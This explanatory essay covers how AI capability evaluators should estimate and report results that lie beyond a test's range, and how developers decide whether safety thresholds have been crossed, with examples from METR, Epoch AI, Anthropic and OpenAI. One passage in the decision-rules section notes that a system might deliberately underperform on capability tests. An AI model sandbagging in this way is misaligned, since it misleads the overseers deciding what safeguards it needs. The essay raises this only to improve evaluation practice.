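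With AI, the link between tests is usually the systems that took more than one of them. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the standard two-parameter item response model to combine results from several maths benchmarks, from the competition problems of MATH Level 5 to the much harder FrontierMath. Systems that took some of the easier and some of the harder questions connect them all to one scale, so the harder questions can still give a useful estimate for a system that passes nearly all the easier ones.

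How well two tests can be linked depends on the systems that take both. A system with a perfect score on the easier test or a zero on the harder one has no finite ability estimate on that test, so it cannot link the two. In the invented test, a system with a 4-hour horizon would pass only about 5% of 256-hour tasks, so it would do little to link the 150 old tasks to a new set of 256-hour tasks. Systems with horizons between 16 and 64 hours would be much more useful. Evaluators should therefore keep access to older models and run them on every new suite.

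Linking error grows with distance from the shared systems. Epoch AI rescaled its maths index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, to make it comparable with another of its indices. If the score of each of these two systems had an independent error of ε points, the resulting error for a system at score *s* would be

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{150-s}{20}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s-130}{20}\right)^2}$$

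The standard error of the converted score is 0.7ε halfway between the two shared systems, 2.2ε at a score of 170, and 3.6ε at 190. The effect of an error in a fitted slope also grows with distance from the shared systems. More shared systems, particularly strong ones, would reduce the error.

Error also accumulates along a chain of linked tests. If each of four links has an independent 10% error in the unit, the unit at the end of the chain is off by about 20%. Leaked questions can also bias a link. If a newer AI system trained on the old test's items, its score on that test overstates its ability, which makes the new test look harder than it is.

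METR's scale does not need linking in principle, because the time a human takes on each task determines its position on the scale. Linking is still a useful check when those times are estimated. With a slope of 0.5, a system with a well-measured horizon of 16 hours should pass about 27% of 64-hour tasks. If several such systems pass half of the tasks that experts estimated at 64 hours, those tasks are about as hard for the systems as 16-hour tasks.

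### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious link of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, in the words of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its central equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic curve, *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. This is the same success curve, applied to the percentage score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of success on one task. Fitting this curve to a large table of scores with many gaps gives the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the available scores. Epoch AI then chooses the zero and the unit by convention. GPT-5's ECI rose from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the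 scale.

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the model. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal units, so one more point does not always represent the same improvement. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a model that scores 27% is one unit below a model that scores 50% and three units below one that scores 88%. Those distances come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is the usual default. Other curves can fit the scores just as well.

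The choice between the logistic and normal curves matters most near a perfect score. With the logistic curve, a rise from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark counts as a slightly larger gain than a rise from 50% to 88%. With the normal curve, it counts as only about two thirds as large. For most comparisons the difference is minor, as Lewis concedes. The correlation between models' ECI scores and their ranks is about 0.97, so plots of the two look much the same.

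Lewis's more serious objection is that people write benchmarks to suit the models of the time. Suppose AI progress slows down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability. Scores on new benchmarks would keep climbing at the usual pace and could hide the slowdown. The item response model can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that benchmark curves differ only in position and slope. A rise from 27% to 50% then has to represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark. Without this assumption, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

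This bears on Epoch AI's test of whether progress had sped up on four measures. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and the maths index. Models that reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Lewis thinks a shared measurement artefact could explain why the ECI and the time horizon agree, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI itself notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and maths, where answers are easy to check.

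Lewis is right about equal units, but an evaluator doesn't always need them. A safety threshold defined by a particular system or a set of tasks requires only a ranking, which the scores give fairly well. Claims about the size of a gap or the speed of progress need equal units. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised METR's estimate from about five hours to twelve. If hours of task length were equal units, that step would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

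### Converting index points into hours

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, so forecasters often convert ECI scores into time horizons. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the ECI for systems that have both, then use the line to estimate a new system's horizon. The method is quick and gives a number even when METR has not tested the system or has no tasks that are long enough.

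For a system that scores above all the others, converting its ECI score to a time horizon is another extrapolation. If the horizon doubled every four ECI points, a system 20 points above the middle of the data would be five doublings above the horizon there. A 10% error in the rate would then change the system's estimated horizon by a factor of 1.4, and the scatter of individual systems around the line would add further uncertainty.

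Lewis notes that METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of a system's total score on the suite. The conversion therefore mostly turns one test score into another. Two test scores can agree well even if neither measures how many hours of human work a system can do, so a tight fit among earlier systems supports the conversion less than it seems to.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also estimated the best system's converted horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's.

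Those last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures as 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. With these numbers, Naam's conversions matched to the companies' own models come to about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Using the adjusted figure therefore changes the OpenAI ratio noticeably, but the gap would not be small at any value from 12 to 16 minutes.

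Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

The conversion is probably not the main cause of the gap. In earlier systems, the 80% horizon was a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of a work week would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. This estimate comes from METR's tasks and doesn't use the ECI, yet it is still 15 to 40 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

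The better explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most valuable work and expects horizons across all such work to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. The human times differ too, because METR's are for someone new to the project. If a newcomer needs five times as long as an employee who knows the code, a task that counts as 16 minutes on the company's scale counts as 80 minutes on METR's.

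Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the critics' replies, could account for more of the gap. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign cannot be done as described, a system would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, this would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter. Together with the newcomer's factor of five, this could explain most of a 33-fold gap, although both factors are only illustrations. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no system could exceed 80% success at any task length.

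These replies imply that a converted horizon applies to tasks like METR's, so using it to predict when AI will take over a company's research is the mistake Naam describes. They also don't fully answer Naam's claim that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts and extrapolations predicted. A fixed difference between the tasks would keep the ratio between the horizons constant, so a growing ratio suggests that AI systems are improving faster on checkable tasks than on everyday work. However, four months at one company is a short record.

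Naam's comparison also contains little or no data from Anthropic, and critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

To link their internal results to METR's properly, the companies would need to run several generations of models on both METR's tasks and a fixed sample of internal work, remove the impossible tasks, and have both employees and newcomers time the rest. This would show how METR's hours convert into each company's hours, and whether the conversion stays the same as models improve.

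## How to report an estimate the test cannot support

Writing and timing new tasks takes months, and evaluators usually have to publish a new system's result sooner. Suppose a system takes the invented test of 150 tasks and passes 59 of the 60 fifteen-minute tasks, 47 of the 50 one-hour tasks, 27 of the 30 four-hour tasks and seven of the ten 16-hour tasks. The ordinary fit gives a 50% time horizon of 63 hours. If the system had passed one more one-hour task and one fewer four-hour task, the estimate would have been 44 hours.

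An evaluator could publish this record in at least six ways:

| Form | For this record | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with an interval | 63 hours (95% interval 15 to about 100,000) | How far luck could move the estimate, if the curve is right | Whether any task is near the estimate |
| Flagged point | 63 hours, beyond the longest tasks | That the figure is an extrapolation | How wrong it could be |
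| Censored estimate | At least 15 hours | A lower limit | That the system is below any higher level |
| Observed success rate | 7 of 10 on 16-hour tasks | What the system did on the hardest tasks | Where its success rate falls to 50% |
| Range over curves | 48 to 102 hours | How much the choice among these curves matters | The effect of luck, or of curves nobody tried |
| No number | – | Nothing about ability | Whether the system was too strong for the test or never took it |

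The interval is from profile likelihood, and the range covers Weibull, logistic and probit curves.

### What "at least 16 hours" means

The censored estimate in the table is 15 hours, although the test's longest tasks take 16 hours and the fitted horizon is 63. Reporting "at least 16 hours" would describe only where the fitted estimate fell, and this record does not support it as a confidence statement. With seven passes out of ten, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 39%, so the true rate on 16-hour tasks could be below one half. The system would have to pass nine of the ten for the hardest tasks alone to show a horizon above 16 hours at that confidence level.

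Both uses of "at least" are reasonable, but readers need to know which one applies. A clear wording for the first is "estimate above 16 hours, the limit of the test," and for the second, "at least 15 hours, with 95% confidence."

The confidence level also affects how uncertain an estimate looks. METR uses 95% intervals, and a commenter on a critical post about its chart pointed out that one-standard-error intervals, at about 70% confidence, would look much narrower. For the invented record, a 68% profile-likelihood interval runs from 25 to about 410 hours. Lowering the confidence level alone cuts the upper end from decades of work to about ten weeks. An evaluator should choose one level for every system before seeing the results.

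### Success rates without a horizon

A success rate on the hardest tasks can be reported without fitting a curve, and it can show patterns that a curve hides. When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, a commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to 16. The logistic curve has to fall as tasks get longer, so it cannot show this increase. A reader who sees only "4 hours 49 minutes" has no reason to ask whether the increase was luck or whether the longer tasks were of a kind that suits AI systems.

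METR's results page has something close to this display. For each system, METR plots each task's human time against the system's success rate and draws the fitted curve through the points. Readers can see how few points there are at the long end. The curve has no interval, though, so readers also need the main chart to judge the uncertainty.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting success against release date for seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. With an ordinary percentage axis, even a very strong system would stay on the chart, because its success rate cannot exceed 100%. But they use a log-odds scale, on which 100% is infinitely high, so a very strong system could still go off the top. They concede that this scale is not intuitive and that exponential growth is harder to see this way. The plotted values are the statistical model's predictions, so an evaluator who wants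 to show actual results would have to add the observed success rates.

Observed rates need suitable intervals too. In a separate set of plots, for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian use the standard formula

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$$

where *N* is the number of runs. That is adequate for a rough check in the middle of the range. If a system passes ten out of ten, however, the formula gives an interval of zero width around 100%, while the exact 95% interval goes down to 69%. The exact binomial interval, counted over tasks or families instead of runs, is safer for the hardest tasks.

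### How METR's reporting changed

METR worded its 2025 estimate for Opus 4.5 carefully. It gave the figure as "around" 4 hours 49 minutes, limited it to "our tasks", and included the 95% interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

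The sentence still left out how long the tasks were. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The upper end of the Opus 4.5 interval was therefore far longer than most tasks in the suite, which a reader could not have known from the interval alone.

A quoted horizon should come with the date and the versions of the suite and the fitting program. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the fitting mistake that had made every slope too shallow, and recorded the correction in a dated log on its results page. Opus 4.6 had been on the page since 20 February, so anyone who quoted its horizon in the first eleven days used a figure that METR later changed. The page also lets readers switch between the current suite and the original one, which give different horizons for the same system.

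On 8 May, METR flagged its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR explained that results in this range are "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage", and The Decoder reports that METR therefore gives no precise estimates above 16 hours. Adding the notice was better than reporting an interval alone, because readers learned from it that the test had too few tasks in this range.

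But the notice applies only to estimates above 16 hours, and estimates well below that can also be unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval extending to 66 hours. A METR employee who posts as LawrenceC agreed that the model's true horizon was "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with that suite. A better rule would flag any estimate whose interval extends past the limit. Under that rule, METR would have flagged Opus 4.6 in February and perhaps Opus 4.5 in December.

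Since November 2026, METR has presented its newest time horizons within a longer written analysis. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. It reports results from the longer, harder suite alongside tasks on which researchers graded the models in words. A grade such as "borderline above the bar" avoids false precision, but readers can interpret it quite differently.

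### The chart that was cut off

LawrenceC was replying to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 post that criticized METR's chart for ending below the top of the Opus 4.6 interval. The cutoff kept readers from seeing how lopsided the interval was, or that the results were compatible with a system a year ahead of the trend. The post called this misleading and METR's confidence intervals "egregious".

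LawrenceC did not accept the word "egregious". Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all systems together, so differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals overlap. LawrenceC did not address the cropped axis directly, but said the real fix was probably "a better way to present this uncertainty." LawrenceC agreed completely that there was a shortage of long tasks and said METR was working on it. One attempt, a task set called MirrorCode that METR built with Epoch AI, had turned out to be less representative than the existing suite and was partly saturated before it was finished.

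The complaint about the axis is correct, and it matters because METR cut off the part a safety reader most needs. Including it would have been easy, since extending a logarithmic axis from 16 to 66 hours takes about as much space as the stretch from one hour to four. If an interval has no upper end, the chart can show an arrow at the edge labeled "no upper limit". For comparisons between systems, METR could publish the interval for the ratio of two horizons, which would answer the post's point about overlap better than a reply in the comments.

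### When there is no number

METR's page lists three recent models without a horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, and it publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it "can stand behind."

That policy is a sensible way to avoid bad numbers, but a missing number could mean that METR never tested the model, that it is still checking the runs, or that the model did too well for the suite to measure. The last of these would be important news, and readers can't recognise it. METR does not say which reason applies to these three gaps, and lack of time could easily explain all of them. A short reason next to each missing number ("not tested", "in progress", "above the range of the test") would be easy to add and would disclose little.

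### How schools and laboratories report results off the scale

School testing programs have to give every pupil a score, including those who answer everything correctly. Many therefore set a highest obtainable scale score and give it to any pupil whose estimated ability is higher or infinite. This is practical, but the top score looks like any other number. Someone who averages a class's scores, or subtracts last year's score from this year's, will treat it as an exact value when it is only a minimum.

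The main American guideline, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), recommends reporting standard errors at several score levels, and near any score used to make a decision, because a test can be precise in the middle of its range and imprecise at the ends. An evaluator of AI systems could do this before testing any system. On the invented test, the standard error for a 64-hour system is more than three times that for a 4-hour system. If a safety threshold were at 64 hours, these figures would show in advance that the test was poorly suited to it.

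Laboratories that measure drugs in blood are stricter. Under ICH M10, the 2022 international guideline for these assays, a laboratory calibrates its method with samples of known concentration, and the highest concentration sets the upper limit of quantification. For most chemical methods, the average measured value at that limit must be within 15% of the true value. If a patient's sample measures above the limit, the laboratory dilutes it, measures it again within the range and multiplies by the dilution factor, rather than extending the calibration curve. If the sample can't be measured again, the laboratory reports the result as "above the limit of quantification".

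Evaluators can handicap a strong AI system to bring it closer to the range of an existing test, much as a chemist dilutes a sample that is too concentrated to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The chemist knows the dilution factor exactly, but there is no known factor for converting a time horizon without written reasoning into one with it.

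Even with the handicap, GPT-6 Astra got near-perfect results on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the suite had few long tasks. The fitted horizon on short-answer tasks was 150 minutes. The post then added ten imaginary benchmarks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed a score of zero on each. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes (confidence interval: 8 minutes to one hour).

The new interval excludes the old estimate, although nobody ran a new test. Its upper end depends on failures the analyst made up, which the calculation treats like observed ones. Assuming zero success on a 96-hour task is probably safe for a model that cannot write out its reasoning, but assuming it at two hours is a much stronger claim when the first fit put the horizon at two and a half hours. The post shows the fits with and without the imaginary tasks side by side, which is the right way to report such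 a range, because readers who saw only the second fit would have mistaken an assumption for a measurement.

### Censored points in a trend line

Other people fit trends to published horizons, and the way an evaluator reports a result affects how they use it. Suppose seven systems come out four months apart, and the true horizon doubles with each one, from one hour to 64 hours. The test cannot measure horizons above 16 hours, so the evaluator reports the last two as "at least 16 hours".

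If an analyst drops "at least" and enters 16 hours for both systems, a straight-line fit to the logarithms gives a doubling time of 5.6 months instead of 4. It predicts 43 hours for the next system, whose true horizon would be 128 hours. The line gets flatter as more systems reach the test's limit, so progress seems to slow down because the test cannot measure longer horizons.

Leaving out the censored systems is better here because the other five lie exactly on the line. But real horizons scatter around a trend. Near the limit, systems that happen to measure high are excluded while those that measure low stay in the data, which again makes the line too flat. Publishing only estimates that an evaluator considers well supported could unintentionally have this effect.

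Entering the extrapolated estimates as if they were exact can also distort the slope, because the newest system is at the end of the line, where a single point has the most influence. If its estimate were four times too high and the other six were right, the doubling time would come out as 3.3 months.

The standard solution is to use exactly what the evaluator knows about each system. Let *y* be the logarithm of a horizon in doublings, *x* the release date, *c* + *gx* the trend line, and σ the typical scatter around it. A system with a located horizon contributes the usual normal density to the likelihood:

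$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y-c-gx}{\sigma}\right)$$

A system known only to be above a limit *L* contributes the probability of being above it:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+gx-L}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst multiplies the contributions and finds the *c*, *g* and σ that maximize the product. Economists call this a tobit model.

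With a scatter of half a doubling and a limit of 16 hours, the second expression is 0.98 if the line passes through 32 hours at that date, 0.50 if 16 hours, and 0.02 if 8 hours. The censored point therefore pulls the line up strongly when the line is below the limit and hardly affects it when the line is well above. In the seven-system example, this method recovers a doubling time of about four months.

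The fit cannot recover what happened above the limit. If growth had sped up after the fifth system, the last two results would still be "at least 16 hours", and the fit would continue the old trend through them. The formula also assumes that the true horizon is at least 16 hours whenever an evaluator reports "at least 16 hours". If the evaluator reports this merely because a noisy estimate came out above 16, the true horizon might be below it. Where the task-by-task results are public, analysts can avoid the problem by fitting the tasks and the trend together, as Jonas Moss did.

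One poorly measured point has little effect on METR's long-run trend. Kwa argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. By a rough calculation, reaching a five-hour horizon takes about 15 doublings from half a second and 12.6 from three seconds, and the many systems in between reduce the effect on the slope much further. A claim that progress sped up during the past year is more sensitive to such errors because it rests on a handful of the newest systems. Kwa also relays a warning from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

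The suite version also matters for trends. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier systems, partly because some models were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier. Trend lines from the two suites are therefore based on different sets of systems and tasks.

Human task times can be censored too. If a person gives up after six hours, we know only that they would have needed more than six hours. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a fair reason not to treat every failure as a censored time, since the standard method assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how long the person would have needed. But leaving out every failure also requires an assumption, which ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed to be substantial.

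### A model report

The most useful report on the invented record first describes what the system did on the longest tasks, then gives the horizon. It names the interval method and keeps the range across curves separate from the interval. It omits the formal upper limit of about 100,000 hours because a reader could mistake it for a finding.

> The longest tasks in this test take people 16 hours, and the system passed seven of these ten tasks (70%; exact 95% interval 35% to 93%). A logistic curve fitted to all 150 results gives a horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, of 63 hours. This is an extrapolation to four times the length of the longest task. The 95% profile-likelihood interval starts at 15 hours and has no usable upper limit. Weibull and probit curves fit about equally well and give horizons of 48 and 102 hours. These figures assume that the tasks are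 independent and that their human times are correct. The test cannot rule out a horizon of one working month (167 hours) or much longer, and it provides no direct evidence about tasks longer than 16 hours.

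## Deciding whether a safety threshold has been crossed

When an evaluator reports that a test cannot rule out a horizon of one working month, somebody still has to decide whether the system needs stronger safeguards. That decision depends on whether evaluators must show that the system is above the safety threshold before anyone acts, or that it is below the threshold before the developer may continue as usual. No statistical method can choose between these two requirements.

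Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, and the only evidence is the invented test of 150 tasks. The table shows how often the results would settle the question at one-sided 95% confidence if the evaluator has to estimate the slope. (The figures are rough, because they use the same normal approximation as Fieller's interval.)

| True horizon | Results show it is below 160 hours | Results show it is above | Neither |
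|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| 16 hours | 61% | under 1% | 39% |
| 64 hours | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| 160 hours | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 256 hours | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Near the threshold, test results usually can't show which side a system is on, so the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. If evaluators must show that a system's horizon is above 160 hours, a system with a 256-hour horizon has a 92% chance of going ahead without new safeguards. If they must show that it is below 160 hours, a system with a 16-hour horizon, a tenth of the threshold, has a 39% chance of getting safeguards it doesn't need.

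A weaker test makes both problems worse. If every task took people 15 minutes, the results would hardly ever show whether a system's horizon was above or below 160 hours. If safeguards required proof that a system had crossed the threshold, nearly every system would go ahead without them. If going ahead without safeguards required proof that the system was below the threshold, nearly every strong system would get them.

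Drug regulators face a similar choice when a company wants to sell a drug that is more convenient than the standard treatment but might work less well. In a non-inferiority trial, the company states in advance how much worse the new drug may be, then has to show that the upper confidence limit on the shortfall is smaller than that margin. Finding no significant difference between the drugs is not enough, because a small trial rarely finds one even when the new drug is worse.

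Regulators also worry about careless trials, because patients who skip their pills make any two drugs look alike. Capability tests have the same weakness. If evaluators give a system poor tools, or the system deliberately underperforms, it will look weaker than it is, and adding more tasks will not correct that.

### Four decision rules

The simplest rule compares the point estimate with the threshold. It treats a false clearance and a false alarm as equally bad and does not account for the estimate's uncertainty. A system with an estimate of 64 hours passes whether the standard error is a tenth of a doubling or three doublings.

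A stricter rule clears a system only if the one-sided upper confidence limit on its capability is below the threshold, as in a non-inferiority trial. JCGM 106, an international guide to using uncertain measurements when inspecting manufactured parts, describes a similar practice of leaving a margin, or "guard band", below the limit. If a part may be at most 10 millimetres wide and the measurement could be off by 0.1, the inspector accepts only parts that measure 9.9 or less. This protects the customer, but the manufacturer loses some good parts that the inspector rejects.

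A third rule chooses whichever decision has the lower expected loss. Let *P* be the probability that the system is above the threshold, and let a false clearance cost *R* times as much as a false alarm. Clearing the system has an expected loss of *RP*, and adding safeguards has an expected loss of 1 − *P*. The developer should therefore add safeguards when

$$P > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With *R* = 10, that means acting when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the uncertainty is symmetrical, using the point estimate is the same as setting *R* to 1, and using a 95% upper limit is the same as setting it to 19. A developer who adopts either of these rules has chosen a value of *R* without saying so.

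Any such ratio is debatable, but a developer can at least show how it was calculated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a false clearance has a 1% chance of leading to $200 billion in damage, and a false alarm costs the developer $200 million in delays and extra security. The ratio is then 10. If the chance of damage is 10%, the ratio is 100, and the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 1%.

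Finally, a developer can treat running out of hard items as a reason to act. On the invented test, it could agree in advance to add safeguards, or at least test further, if a system passes five or more of the ten 16-hour tasks. This fallback rule doesn't require a curve or a slope. A 64-hour system would trigger it about 97% of the time, a 16-hour system 62% of the time, and a 4-hour system about 10% of the time. The 62% rate means a lot of false alarms for a system so far below the threshold. These are a minor problem if the automatic response is more testing, but a serious one if it is a halt in development.

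### The decision for a 64-hour system

The system's estimate is 64 hours, which is 1.32 doublings below the threshold of 160. To turn this into a probability, the evaluator can start with a flat prior on the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling is equally likely beforehand, and treat the error in the estimate as normal. The probability is then

$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2(160/64)}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

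where SE is the standard error in doublings. If the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same results, the standard error is 1.78 and *P* is about 23%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 485 hours. With a cost ratio of 10, the developer should add safeguards.

If the evaluator treats the slope as known to be 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.69 with the same record of passes and failures. *P* is then about 3%, the upper limit is about 140 hours, and the developer can clear the system.

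The normal approximation is poor for this system, so the evaluator should check whether the decision survives other methods:

| Assumptions | Probability of exceeding 160 hours | One-sided 95% upper limit | Decision at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope estimated, normal error in ability | 23% | 485 hours | Add safeguards |
| Slope estimated, normal errors in the line (Fieller) | 28% | 7,200 hours | Add safeguards |
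| Slope estimated, deliberately wide prior | 24% | about 800 hours | Add safeguards |
| Slope estimated, narrow trend prior | under 1% | about 70 hours | Clear |
| Slope known | 3% | 140 hours | Clear |

The upper limits in the top three rows differ by a factor of 15, but the probabilities are nearly the same and the decision is identical. An evaluator who cannot defend a particular upper limit may therefore still be able to defend a decision. In the two rows where the system is cleared, the result depends on information from outside the test, either about how fast success falls or about what the next system should be like.

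A moderate assumption about the slope gives an answer in between. If earlier systems' slopes had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the evaluator could use that as a prior for the new system's slope, and *P* would be about 10%, just enough to act. With a standard deviation of 0.08, *P* would be about 8%, and the developer could clear the system. The decision therefore depends on whether the standard deviation of slopes between systems is above or below about 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6's fitted slope was about 0.4 when roughly 0.6 had been usual, so a standard deviation of 0.08 would be hard to justify.

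In this example, the decision depends less on the cost ratio than on whether the slope is estimated or known. Adding safeguards is the better decision at any cost ratio above about 3.4 if the slope is estimated, but only above about 35 if it is known.

### Margins and expiry dates

A decision about today's model also has to hold until the next test. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported. At that rate, six months multiply a horizon by

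$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

A developer that tests every six months should therefore compare the current model with a cutoff of 160/3.2, or about 50 hours. The 64-hour system's point estimate is already above that, so assuming a known slope no longer keeps the system below the cutoff.

The same arithmetic shows how long a clearance lasts before a system's successors need a new assessment. If horizons double every *D* months, a clearance with upper limit *U* and threshold *T* lasts *D* log₂(*T*/*U*) months. With an upper limit of 140 hours, it would last about three weeks. For a 4-hour system, whose upper limit is about 7.3 hours, it would last about 16 months.

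This margin is better supported than a toxicologist's usual factor of ten, but it comes from a trend across many companies' models. It is probably too large if the developer only fine-tunes the same model between tests. It can also be too small, since METR's estimate more than doubled between two consecutive Claude Opus releases. A model's measured capability can rise without further training if users find better tools or prompts for it. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

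Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In a 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing.

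The company also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. That is a reasonable trade-off, but at the recent doubling rate it raises the margin needed from 1.8 to 3.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

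### Is it worth testing further first?

More testing is useful only if it could change the decision. If the loss from one false alarm is 1, adding safeguards to the 64-hour system has an expected loss of 0.77, because there is a 77% chance that it doesn't need them. Clearing it has an expected loss of 2.3.

Ten more 64-hour tasks would reduce the standard error from 1.78 to about 1.04 doublings. There is a 48% chance that their results would bring *P* below 9%, which would let the developer clear the system. Averaged over all possible results, the expected loss from the better decision would fall from 0.77 to about 0.41 times the loss from a false alarm. The tasks are therefore worth about 0.36 of a false alarm, or around $70 million if a false alarm costs $200 million. Timing them would take about 2,560 hours of successful human work.

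The expected benefit of running sixty more 15-minute tasks would be only about 0.02 times the loss from a false alarm. *P* would still be above 9% more than nine times in ten, so the developer would nearly always add safeguards anyway.

The risk continues while people write and time the new tasks, so if *P* is above the limit, the developer should normally add the safeguards first and keep them in place during testing. If the alarm proves false, the only loss is the burden of the safeguards until the results arrive. Waiting to add them makes sense when the system is not yet in use, because delaying its use is itself a safeguard.

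### Acting before the answer is known

Anthropic followed this order in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. These aim to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to stop criminals from stealing the model. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. According to the company's full report, Anthropic could not rule out the need because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests.

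This is a fallback rule, and the evidence for it was a comparison between two models, which did not require knowing where either stood relative to the threshold. The company had begun preparing the safeguards around the release of Sonnet 3.7, expecting that a later model might need them, and this reduced the burden of a possible false alarm. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

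OpenAI did something similar with Astra, and further testing settled the question. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

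On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had run more evaluations and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A rule that required proof would have left the model under weaker controls for those 25 days. One correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are false, but it shows that "cannot rule out" can be a useful early signal.

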